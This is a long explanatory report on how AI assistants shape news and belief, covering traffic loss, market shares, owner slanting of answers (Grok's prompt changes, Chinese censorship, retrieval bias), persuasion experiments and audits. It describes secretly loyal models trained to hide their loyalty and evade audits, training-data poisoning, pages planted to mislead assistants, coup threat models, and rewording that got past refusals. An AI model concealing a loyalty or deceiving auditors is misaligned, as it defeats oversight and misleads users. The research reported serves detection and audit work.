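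Publishers blame the summaries for a loss of readers. Chartbeat, which measures traffic for news websites, found that visits from Google search to more than 2,500 of them fell by a third between November 2024 and November 2025. Google said in August 2025 that the total number of clicks it sends to websites had stayed roughly stable. Both could be true if clicks moved from news sites to other sites. Chartbeat's figures also can't separate the effect of AI from other changes Google made to search.

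Chatbots have not made up the loss. *Which of the top 1,000 websites get the most visits* (locaihost_data, 2026), a blog post based on data from the traffic-measurement company Similarweb, estimates that chatbots sent 0.52 per cent of visits to those websites in September 2026. Search engines sent 28 times as many. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* reports OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT now handles about one search-like query for every five on Google. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how it made the comparison. If both figures are roughly right, a ChatGPT search leads to a visit about a fifth as often as a Google search.

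Users describe themselves as more diligent. In the 27 markets where the Reuters Institute asked, 4 per cent of all respondents said they always or often click through from chatbots to the original news, compared with 19 per cent for search and 17 per cent for social media. But only 9 per cent of people in those markets use chatbots for news at all, so more than four in ten of those users say they do this. People tend to overstate such habits. Those who click through from chatbots are more likely than users of search or social media to want to verify the story or find out more about its source.

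Lost visits affect the supply of information as well as its selection. A newspaper earns money from readers who see its advertisements or subscribe, so with fewer readers it may not be able to pay for as much reporting. An assistant's owner could then face fewer independent reports that contradict it, even without suppressing any.

### Whether a few websites supply most of the citations

Pew's browsing data suggest that Google's AI summaries rely on the biggest sites no more than its ordinary search results do. Wikipedia, YouTube and Reddit together accounted for 15 per cent of the sources in the summaries and 17 per cent of those in the ordinary results. Marketing firms often claim that a handful of websites, above all Reddit and Wikipedia, supply most of the links in AI answers. Their percentages are poor evidence, because the firms choose the test questions themselves and many of them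 sell advice on how to get cited.

News may be more concentrated. In 2025 the computer scientist Kai-Cheng Yang analysed more than 366,000 citations in answers from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity models. About 9 per cent were to news sources, and a few outlets received a large share of those. But each company's models tended to cite different outlets.

A company's contracts can also affect which outlets its assistant cites. In early 2026 the Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank, published the results of putting 100 news questions to four AI tools. ChatGPT cited *The Guardian*, which has a licensing agreement with OpenAI, in 58 per cent of its answers. It never cited the BBC, which blocks OpenAI's software from collecting its pages. The test was small and covered only one country, but it suggests that Britain's largest news organisation can be absent from a popular assistant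 by its own choice, and that many users would have no reason to notice.

### How much news passes through one assistant

The argument about an AI leader depends on how much of what people learn passes through a single company's assistant. Published market shares differ widely and are measured in different ways. Infobae's *ChatGPT y Gemini dominan como los asistentes de IA más usados* (2026) reports Similarweb's figures for visits to assistants' websites. Graphite also used Similarweb's data but added visits through apps. Fortune (2026) reports Apptopia's figures for the app market, while Statcounter (2026) counts clicks from chatbots to other websites. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) draws on a survey that asked Americans which chatbots they use.

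| What the figure counts | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website visits, September 2026 | 56.4% | 25.0% | 9.6% |
| Website and app visits, July to September 2026 | 81.4% | 5.0% | 6.8% |
| App market share, early 2026 | 45.3% | 25.2% | – |
| Clicks to other websites, March 2026 | 78.2% | 8.7% | 2.9% |
| US adults who ever use it, February 2026 | 44% | 24% | 6% |

All five rank ChatGPT first, but their figures for its share range from under half to over four-fifths. Most also leave out assistants used inside other products, such as Copilot in Microsoft's Windows and Office. Headlines about a changing share are therefore hard to interpret. In June, *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026) reported that ChatGPT had lost its majority, but in September it still had a majority of website visits by Similarweb's count.

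These shares don't match the capability rankings. Anthropic's models ranked above Google's in June, but Claude got less than half as many website visits as Gemini in September. Infobae attributes much of Gemini's growth to Google's other products, which bring Gemini to people who weren't looking for an assistant. As with data centres and cables, a company's existing business can matter more than having the best model.

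A rough estimate of one assistant's share of all news is the product of three numbers. Take the 10 per cent of people who use chatbots for news each week, assume that one assistant has 60 per cent of that use, and assume that its users get 20 per cent of their news from it:

0.10 × 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.012, or 1.2 per cent.

Nobody has measured the last number, but it fits the survey reasonably well. If the one user in ten who calls AI a main source gets 60 per cent of their news from it, and the other nine get 15 per cent, the average is 19.5 per cent. The next table shows how changing each number affects the estimate.

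| Scenario | Weekly reach | Market share | Share of each user's news | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10% | 60% | 20% | 1.2% |
| One assistant takes the whole market | 10% | 100% | 20% | 2% |
| Users get all their news from assistants | 10% | 60% | 100% | 6% |
| Everyone uses assistants for news | 100% | 60% | 20% | 12% |
| Half of people get half their news this way | 50% | 60% | 50% | 15% |
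| All three numbers reach 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 51% |

Doubling any one of the three numbers doubles the result, but some have more room to grow than others. Weekly reach could still rise tenfold and the share of each user's news fivefold, while even a complete monopoly would raise the market share by only two-thirds. The total therefore depends more on how many people get news from assistants, and how much of their news they get that way, than on competition between assistants. An assistant would need about 80 per cent on all three measures to carry half of all news.

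Weekly reach will get to 50 per cent in about 13 years if it keeps rising by three points a year, or in about four and a half years if it keeps growing by 43 per cent a year, as it did between the last two surveys. Two surveys are far too few to show which is more likely.

The estimate may be too low because it assumes that everyone consumes the same amount of news. If chatbot users consume twice as much as other people, the estimate rises from 1.2 to 2.2 per cent. But ChatGPT's share of chatbot use may be smaller for news than for other things. *Which AI chatbot does each industry depend on?* (locaihost_data, 2026) reports that ChatGPT accounts for 39.6 per cent of chatbot referrals to the typical news site, compared with 83.5 per cent to the typical university site. With a 40 per cent share, the estimate falls to 0.8 per cent. Referrals are an imperfect guide because some assistants give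 more links than others, and Perplexity sends more of its traffic to news sites.

Google's share of the news people get could be larger than ChatGPT's even though Gemini's is smaller. Suppose that 54 per cent of people see an AI summary in search results each week, that Google produces 90 per cent of these summaries, and that they supply 3 per cent of the news those people get. Google's summaries would then account for about 1.5 per cent of all news, not counting Gemini. The 3 per cent is a guess, but a company that reaches so many people could have as much influence as the leading assistant while supplying much less to each user.

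All these results are far below what decisive control would require, but they cover only news. Using the 24 per cent who looked for information with AI each week in 2025, instead of the 10 per cent who use it for news, raises one assistant's share to 2.9 per cent if the other assumptions stay the same. The results are also averages, and some groups rely on assistants much more than others do. Someone who has no doctor to consult might get nearly all her information about her illness from an assistant.

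### Whether people could leave an assistant that knows them

A personal agent may be harder to replace than a chatbot, since anyone can open a second chatbot in another browser tab. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced agents called dots, which run continuously and act without a prompt. A dot can watch its user's email and calendar and point out changes the user may have missed. With permission, it can also log in to websites using credentials from a password manager, and in the United States it can pay for purchases that the user confirms. Mediasat reports that each dot will soon have its own email address.

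Someone who switches to another company's agent has to grant these permissions again and correct mistakes that the old agent had learned to avoid. They may also have grown used to the old agent. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), people use ChatGPT more often and for a wider range of tasks over time. Some people won't have chosen their agent, because OpenAI switches dots on by default for companies with its Enterprise plan.

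Other things are easier to move. Emails and calendars stay with Google, Microsoft or Apple, and a rival's agent can connect to the same accounts. Anthropic offers a tool that copies what another assistant remembers about a user into Claude. Google is in a stronger position than OpenAI or Anthropic because it runs both the assistant and many of the accounts the assistant needs.

Many people seem to use more than one chatbot. Pew asked American adults about seven of them in February 2026. The percentages who use each one add up to 116, but only 49 per cent of adults use any chatbot, The Next Web (2026) reported, so the average user has at least two. That average overstates how many independent answers people get. Someone may use Copilot at work and ChatGPT at home without ever asking both the same question, and Copilot relies largely on OpenAI's models, so a flaw or slant in those models could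 appear in both.

Users can also move to another assistant quickly. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and Claude rose to first place in Apple's American app store. During a campaign called QuitGPT, Claude's share of clicks from chatbots to other websites doubled between February and March. The surge had cooled by April, according to Statcounter's *ChatGPT falls to all-time low* (2026). Although ChatGPT's share of website visits fell from 71.8 to 56.4 per cent in the year to September, its number of visits rose slightly between January and September. Its rivals seem to have grown mainly by adding users and uses, so the figures are better evidence that people try several assistants than that they abandon one.

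Relying too much on people's ability to switch services is risky, because they may stay for many years even when they can leave at any moment. For two decades people have been able to change search engines in a few seconds, yet Google has kept about nine-tenths of the world's searches. Many users thought it was the best, and Google also paid phone makers and browser companies billions of dollars to make it the default.

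Agents could also weaken the protection that comes from using several assistants. A person who doubts an answer can put the same question to another company's model, but if an agent decides which of the morning's stories to mention, its user won't know to ask about the ones it omits. If agents become a common way to follow the news, they could greatly raise the estimated share of each user's news that comes through AI, even if no more people used AI. For now, OpenAI offers dots only to paying customers, who make up about 8 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users.

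## Can an owner slant an assistant's answers without being found out?

Suppose the factory that poisoned the river belongs to a major investor in an AI company, and most local people use that company's assistant. The company can't erase the newspaper's report, but it can change what its assistant writes about the pollution. It could do this at five points, which differ in how precisely the company can target the change and what evidence it leaves.

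| Where the owner intervenes | What it might do about the river story | Precision | Evidence left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Leave out the newspaper's reports, or add text that clears the factory | Low, because the same facts appear in other text | Files that outsiders rarely see |
| Post-training, the stage that sets a model's manner and refusals | Reward answers that call the pollution unproven | High, with some risk of side effects | Example answers, and the staff who prepared them |
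| Standing instructions, which the model receives before every conversation | Add a line telling it to distrust the newspaper | Low, because one line can affect many topics | The text itself, and a sudden change in answers |
| Retrieved sources | Favour the factory's website over the newspaper's | High for particular outlets | Links to the chosen pages, but not to the rejected ones |
| Personalisation | Slant answers only for people who will vote on the factory's permit | Potentially very high | Very little, because users get different answers anyway |

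Outsiders usually see only an assistant's answers. Rafael Batista, who studies AI at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR for *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) that companies don't disclose how they train their commercial models or choose sources, so it is hard to know what biases affect the answers.

### Instructions are quick to change but hard to aim

The best-documented cases involve Grok, the assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In February 2025, users of X found that Grok's standing instructions told it to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. The Decoder (2025) reports that Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI, and said that reviewers had missed the change. He also pointed out that anyone could read the instructions.

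At about 3:15 a.m. California time on 14 May, someone changed the instructions for the version of Grok that replies to posts on X. According to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*, for several hours it brought up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions. Users quickly noticed. xAI called the change unauthorised. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* says the company promised stricter checks and a team to monitor answers around the clock. xAI also began publishing Grok's instructions but, according to Neowin, didn't disclose who was responsible.

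The changes in July were company policy. Musk had complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media", and xAI told Grok to assume that some media information was biased. Fortune (2025) reported on 8 July that users had noticed a shift to the right. xAI had also told Grok to give "politically incorrect" answers, and Grok soon praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The company apologised and withdrew the "politically incorrect" instruction, then restored an earlier version of it about a week later.

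*The New York Times* measured the effect by asking Grok 41 political questions under the different sets of instructions xAI had used. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that by 11 July the answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. But about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to FlowingData (2025). A version sold to businesses without these instructions gave much more neutral answers. The test is strong evidence that the instructions caused the slant and that xAI couldn't reliably control which way they moved the answers.

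Users noticed all of these changes within days, partly because Grok replies to posts in public, where thousands of people can read the same answer. Most conversations with ChatGPT are private. Nobody can count the undetected cases, so the known ones don't show how often an owner would be caught. Discovery also didn't settle who was to blame, since in February and May the public had only xAI's word that an employee had acted alone.

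Publishing an assistant's instructions helps only if the published text is complete. UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92% of responses, while GPT chose Democrats* reports that in a later study of Grok 4.7, each request sent through xAI's developer interface contained about 1,240 extra tokens (words or parts of words) that the researchers could neither see nor remove. Outsiders can't check whether the hidden text is harmless.

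An owner may also advertise a slant instead of hiding it. An xAI spokesperson told Fox News that Grok 4.20 was "the only non-woke AI in existence" (*Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform*). Customers who choose it for that reason aren't deceived, but an openly partisan assistant is unlikely to win over the people who most disagree with its owner.

### Training can target a topic

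Post-training lets an owner slant answers more precisely, and Chinese models provide the clearest evidence. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values". A technical standard published in 2024 asks developers to show that their models refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5 per cent of a set of permitted ones. The authorities want precise censorship because a model that refused everything would be useless.

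In a study published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2026, the political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating the test many times. DeepSeek refused 36 per cent of the questions and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 per cent, compared with less than 3 per cent for OpenAI's and Meta's models. When the Chinese models did answer, their responses were shorter and contained more errors. One response described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist.

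Pan and Xu asked the questions in both Chinese and English, and the Chinese models were more evasive than the others in both languages. Censored Chinese websites make poor training data, which could make a model evasive about Chinese politics without anyone intending it. But uncensored text is plentiful in English, so the evasiveness there suggests that the developers' deliberate choices mattered more than gaps in the data.

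Users can easily tell when an assistant refuses to answer, but it is much harder to tell when an answer leaves something out. In 2025 Peiran Qiu, Siyi Zhou and Emilio Ferrara gave 646 politically sensitive prompts to DeepSeek's R1, a model that displays its reasoning before it answers. Its final answers often left out material that appeared in the reasoning, such as references to government accountability and civic protest. The researchers found these omissions by comparing the answers with the displayed reasoning. If DeepSeek had hidden the reasoning, they would have had to know in advance what was missing.

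R1 is also open-weight, so other people could change it. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version it had retrained to answer questions on about 300 topics that the original avoided. Users of a closed model can only switch to another assistant or ask the owner to change the model.

Training a model to avoid one topic may affect its work on others. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that 19 per cent of the programs R1 wrote in its basic test had serious security flaws. When the request mentioned that the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure rose to 27 per cent. CrowdStrike couldn't establish the cause, but if political training was responsible, testers could detect a slant on one subject through tests of something quite different.

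An owner also doesn't need much money to change a model's politics. Rozado (2025) notes in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* that relatively cheap fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples, has moved models to the left, the centre or the right. Changing the original training data is much less precise. A leading model is trained on trillions of words, and an owner who removed the newspaper's articles would also have to find every blog, council document and court record that mentioned the poisoned river.

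### Choosing what the assistant reads

An assistant that searches the web can give a slanted answer even if its underlying model is not slanted. In July 2025, users found that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. When Willison (*Grok*, 2025) asked it which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, it searched for Musk's posts on his first attempt. In one answer on the same subject, 54 of 64 citations concerned Musk's views, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025).

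Nobody outside xAI has shown that the company intended Grok to search for Musk's views. Grok's published instructions didn't tell it to consult him, and Willison suspected that the model had inferred from Musk's ownership of xAI that his opinion mattered. The searches were visible in Grok's reasoning log, and xAI soon changed the model to stop them. A company that hid both the log and the links could have let such searches continue for much longer.

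A larger study suggests how much a model's choice of sources can affect its answers. Convovo, a research studio led by Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, asked two models which candidate a voter should choose in nearly 500 races in the 2026 US midterm elections. Grok 4.7 recommended the Republican in 92 per cent of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol recommended the Democrat in 97 per cent. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* reports that Grok cited a Christian conservative voter guide in 39 per cent of its answers and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23 per cent. GPT relied heavily on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit. It also searched more often for Democratic candidates and sometimes overlooked their Republican opponents.

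Parikh then repeated 30 of the races with web search turned off.

| Recommendation without web search | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 24 | 3 |
| Republican | 1 | 0 |
| No choice | 5 | 27 |

Grok's preference for Republicans disappeared, while GPT's preference for Democrats mostly remained. Parikh concluded that GPT's leaning probably comes from the model itself and Grok's largely from its searches and sources. Thirty races is a small sample. OpenAI also objected that the study used a developer interface and required a choice, whereas ChatGPT declines to recommend candidates. Parikh replied that simple rewording got around the refusals in both companies' consumer apps, with largely the same results.

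Together, the two results are good evidence that retrieval alone can make an assistant strongly partisan, and that users are unlikely to discover this by following links. Someone who opens a conservative voter guide can see that it is conservative, but can't see the searches that led the assistant there or the searches it never made. Neither result shows that an owner ordered the slant.

Asking several assistants the same question won't help if they all rely on the same source. Prem and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI Election Policy*, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all direct people who ask how to vote to information from Democracy Works, a non-profit. This is probably good, since the organisation works with election officials. But a mistake in its data could appear in all three companies' assistants, and users who compared them would take their agreement as confirmation.

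An owner can also create the source. On 27 October 2025 xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia of about 885,000 articles written or adapted by Grok. Many articles closely copied Wikipedia, which Musk considers biased, but others differed from it on politics and on Musk himself. Readers could suggest corrections, but xAI used software to accept or reject them. Within weeks, Harold Triedman and Alexios Mantzarlis of Cornell Tech compared the two encyclopedias and found that Grokipedia cited the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times.

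Readers can check Grokipedia for slant because it shows everyone the same text and Wikipedia offers an obvious comparison. But Grokipedia also reaches people who never visit it, through other companies' assistants. In January 2026 *The Guardian* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had cited Grokipedia nine times in its answers to just over a dozen questions. GPT-5.2 didn't cite it on several subjects where Grokipedia was already known for falsehoods, so the problem was greatest with obscure facts that few people would check. The owner of one assistant can therefore influence a rival's answers, which makes asking a second assistant a weaker safeguard.

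### Slight and personal slants

The largest test of personalisation so far took place just before the 2026 midterms. Princeton researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with close Senate races. Software sent the same political questions four times from each person's account, twice with ChatGPT's memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. Two models from different companies scored each answer from −3 (favours Democrats) to +3 (favours Republicans), with no indication of whether it had used memory.

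CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports that answers with memory moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 of a standard deviation, a measure of how much scores normally vary. They were at least a point closer to that party 19 per cent of the time and at least a point further away 14 per cent. The cited websites leaned no further left or right, and the tone towards candidates was the same. The slant apparently came from what the answers emphasised, so a reader who checked the links and looked for loaded language would have missed it.

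The effect was small, and it served the user's preferences rather than OpenAI's. When the team repeated the test with 167 users a week after the vote, the pull towards the user's party was slightly weaker and no longer statistically significant. But personalisation is likely to become much stronger. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026), Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google expect future agents to remember users' histories and preferences over long periods and tailor their answers far more closely than they can now.

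An auditor needs more people to detect a slant that is small or affects only a small share of users. Suppose an owner slants an assistant's answers about a river to favour a factory. The auditor collects one answer about the river from each person in two groups, only one of which uses the assistant, and scores how favourable each answer is to the factory. If the slant moves the average score by *d* standard deviations, the auditor needs about 15.7/*d*² people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting it at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If the owner slants the answers of only a fraction *f* of users, the average moves by *f* × *d*, and the auditor needs about 15.7/(*f* × *d*)² people in each group.

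| Size of slant (standard deviations) | Users affected | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All | 16 |
| 0.5 | All | 63 |
| 0.1 | All | 1,570 |
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1,570 |
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 157,000 |

A large slant aimed at one user in a hundred is therefore much harder to find than a slight one aimed at everybody. But if the auditor can guess which users the owner would target, such as the voters who will decide on the factory's permit, 16 of them are enough to reveal the slant.

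The Princeton team needed only 160 people because it asked each person several questions and compared their answers with memory on and off. This is an efficient way to study a feature that users can turn off. But an owner who wanted to hide a slant could keep it in place whatever the setting, and the comparison would not detect it.

Auditors who compare different companies' assistants also have no neutral assistant to measure against. *The Washington Post* tested four chatbots in June 2026. The conservative Western Journal reports in *Washington Post Investigates AI Bias, Finds Every Major Chatbot Is Liberal* that the newspaper found 80 per cent of ChatGPT's answers leaned left, as did 43 per cent of Claude's, 40 per cent of Grok's and 7 per cent of Gemini's. A third of Grok's answers leaned right. Fox News quotes OpenAI as claiming that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's responses show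 detectable political bias.

The two figures may be compatible, because the newspaper asked political questions, while OpenAI's figure covers ordinary use, which is mostly about other things. Judges may also disagree about what counts as bias. The comparison shows that the assistants differ, but not which of them an owner has deliberately slanted.

Repeating the same test over time avoids some of this trouble, because each assistant is compared with its own earlier answers. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you* (2026) found that before the vote, 78 per cent of answers to requests for voting advice cited Democracy Works, but a week later none did. ChatGPT also named one candidate as better in 34 of 616 answers, up from 2 of 576. The later questions were in the past tense, which may explain part of the difference. A user who hadn't kept the earlier answers could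 not have noticed either change.

Audits also take time. The first Princeton audit finished on 3 November, the day of the election, and the team published its preliminary results on 18 November. An owner who wanted to influence a single election would only need to hide the slant until voting ended.

### Secret loyalties and what audits can find

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about a slant that the model itself conceals. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, they compare a secretly loyal AI system to a human spy, who appears to serve an institution while working for someone else. They think an executive at a leading AI company is most likely to install such a loyalty, but also mention government officials, senior employees and foreign adversaries. They mainly fear that the armed forces could adopt such systems, which could then help stage a coup. An assistant with such a loyalty could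 give its owner's opponents bad advice, or leave out the river story only when a user seemed likely to act on it.

They accept that this would currently be very difficult to do unnoticed in a prominent system, since it would take a lot of technical work that many people might see. But they expect it to become easier. AI could do the work for an executive, with few human developers left to object. Auditors might have weaker AI than the company they were checking. And once a company's internal systems were secretly loyal, they could pass that loyalty on to the models they helped build.

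Researchers have started building slanted models to test whether the slant can be detected. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained three small open-weight models to favour a particular politician. When users already held extreme views that would benefit this politician, the models encouraged them to act on those views in about 70 per cent of conversations, compared with at most 1 per cent when the conversation was about a different politician. Otherwise the models behaved like ordinary assistants.

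Auditors who could only converse with the models, or give them text to continue, did very badly. When they didn't know the politician's name, none of five standard techniques detected the loyalty in any model, even when the auditors knew what kind of user would trigger it. Once they knew the name, the best technique succeeded in 17 per cent of attempts on one model. Checking the training data worked much better. An AI monitor read a hundred examples from a mixture in which one in eight had been planted to create the loyalty. It gave its highest level of concern to seven examples, five of which were planted.

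Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report less gloomy results in *AuditBench*. They created 56 models with hidden behaviours of 14 kinds, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret geopolitical loyalties, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about what it was hiding. At least one guess was right in 35.5 per cent of runs when the investigator could only chat, and in 58 per cent when it had the best additional tool. But the tools helped little with the hardest models, which had been trained on examples of the behaviour and given the strongest training against confessing.

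Behaviours that appear in ordinary conversation were the easiest to find. A loyalty that activates only in rare circumstances can escape an audit, but it affects few answers. To shape what most people know about the river, an assistant would have to slant its answers to most of the people who asked, and each of those answers would give an auditor a chance to notice. A slant that reaches more people is therefore harder to hide. But an owner could influence a small, powerful audience, such as the judges and legislators Hadshar worries about, with very few slanted answers.

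Both studies used models much smaller than the leading ones, and the investigator in *AuditBench* was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025. Better AI will help auditors as well as owners. But access may matter more than skill. In an exercise Anthropic ran in 2025, three teams that could examine a model's parameters and training data found its hidden objective, while a fourth that could only converse with it failed. An owner who installed a secret loyalty would also decide who could see that data, so outsiders could use the best method of detection only if a law or contract gave them access.

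### Outsiders can plant things too

Owners don't fully control what their assistants write, because other people can publish text that the models may learn from or find. Souly and colleagues, cited by Lamerton and Roger, found that about 250 planted documents were enough to give models of up to 13 billion parameters a hidden trigger. This shows that a tiny share of the training data can affect a model without its owner's knowledge. However, the trigger only made the models produce gibberish, so the result doesn't show that 250 documents could change a political opinion.

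Governments may influence models on a larger scale without targeting them. In 2025 the sociologist Hannah Waight and colleagues found a large amount of text matching Chinese state-scripted news in a public collection used to train models. They also found that commercial assistants answered the same questions about China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English. American companies' models had apparently picked up some of Beijing's slant from the Chinese text they were trained on.

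Planting pages for an assistant to find is easier still. In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published an article on his own website that ranked him the best hot dog eater among technology journalists, citing a made-up championship. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI were repeating the claim, though Claude was not. This worked because nobody else had written about the subject.

The same condition may explain why two tests of whether chatbots repeat Russian propaganda reached different results. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites, reported that ten chatbots repeated false claims spread by a pro-Russian network called Pravda in 33 per cent of their answers. Later that year, researchers writing in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* tested four chatbots and found that 5 per cent of answers repeated the network's falsehoods and 8 per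 cent cited its websites. They argued that chatbots mostly cite such sites when reliable sources have published little on a question.

Suppose a factory has poisoned a river near a small town. The factory could publish a dozen reassuring pages, which might change every assistant's answers about the river without the factory investing in any of the assistants. If an assistant then told residents that the water was safe, they would have difficulty telling whether its owner had slanted the answer or the factory's pages had skewed it.

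## How far does a slanted or persuasive AI change what people believe?

An owner who slants an assistant's answers gains little unless readers believe them. Researchers have run experiments on three ways an assistant might change what people believe. If a woman who lives by the poisoned river asks whether the factory should get a new permit, the assistant can argue openly that it should. It can slant its ordinary help, for instance by suggesting mild words for the pollution when she writes to the council. It can also choose her sources, putting the factory's website first and leaving out the newspaper's report. Researchers have measured the effect of open persuasion best, but an owner who wanted to avoid notice would prefer one of the other two methods.

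### Open persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several groups of human persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether they were writing to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic. The table shows how much further each kind of persuader moved people's ratings than the control chat did.

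| Persuader | Number of people | Average shift (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI | – | about 13 |
| AI held to human speed and message length | – | about 10 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching consisted of two four-hour sessions in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. Their small improvement afterwards may have been due to chance.

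The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Its messages averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers slowed it down and shortened its messages, it made only about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters.

AI also persuaded people to donate small sums. In a separate experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI increased the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers increased it by 7 pence.

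Most of the change in opinion faded. In September 2026 the researchers questioned 2,782 of the participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect on this group had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. In the charity experiment, participants received another bonus about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave.

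A year earlier, a larger set of experiments found a similar immediate effect. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. People who talked to models told only to be persuasive moved 8.3 points further than a control group that had no persuasive conversation. When the models were told to supply facts and evidence, people moved 10.6 points further than the control group. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained. The researchers estimated that a model with every advantage they tested would move people by 15.9 points on average, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5 points.

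Voters can be harder to persuade about candidates than about policies. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes experiments by Hause Lin and colleagues in which more than 2,300 Americans talked to an AI that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the AI's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and about a third of the effect lasted a month. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that this was "not a huge effect" but larger than he would expect from campaign advertisements. In Canada and Poland the shifts were about ten points, according to The Doctor Will See You Now, a health news site. They also reached double figures in Massachusetts, where the AI argued about a ballot proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, a subject on which Americans probably had less firm opinions than they had about Trump.

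A shift in opinion does not necessarily lead to a vote or other action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) describes experiments that used AI to try to persuade 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions or give money to political causes. The AI's effects on people's opinions did not reliably match its effects on their actions.

### Whether the best AI is the best persuader

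The 2025 experiments suggest that persuasion improves little, if at all, with a model's general ability, so a capability lead may not give its owner much of a lead over opinion. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that ten times as much computing power in training would add only 1.6 points to a model's persuasive effect. Two versions of GPT-4o, probably the same size but with different post-training, were 3.5 points apart. The researchers also had a second model pick the most persuasive of at least a dozen draft replies from a small open-weight model at each turn. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older version of GPT-4o.

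A campaign or a rival company could therefore argue almost as well as the leader, as long as it could get people to listen. The leader's main advantage would be its audience. The leader would also decide which positions its assistant is willing to argue for. Hackenburg and colleagues point out in their 2026 paper that this choice could favor one side of a contest even if both sides had equal access to the same AI.

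The owner wouldn't need to make the assistant lie. In the 2025 experiments, 81 per cent of the models' claims were rated accurate in fact-checking. The most persuasive set-ups were less accurate, and about 30 per cent of the claims they made were false. But when the researchers told one model to use invented information, it became no more persuasive, so the errors may be a by-product of making so many claims. The participants in 2026 were very bad at noticing errors. Whether they thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the proportion of false claims they read.

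### Slant in ordinary help

People are less likely to be on guard when they ask an AI a question than when it spends a quarter of an hour defending a policy. *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) tested how people respond to chatbots with a liberal slant, a conservative slant or none, without telling participants which one they were using. GeekWire's *AI chatbots sway political opinions but education could offer protection* reports that there were 299 participants, about half of them Republicans and half Democrats. They used the chatbot to learn about obscure subjects such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve. Members of both parties moved towards the chatbot's slant. UW News' *With just a few messages, biased AI chatbots swayed people's political views* (2025) reports that the slanted chatbots often swayed people by reframing the topic.

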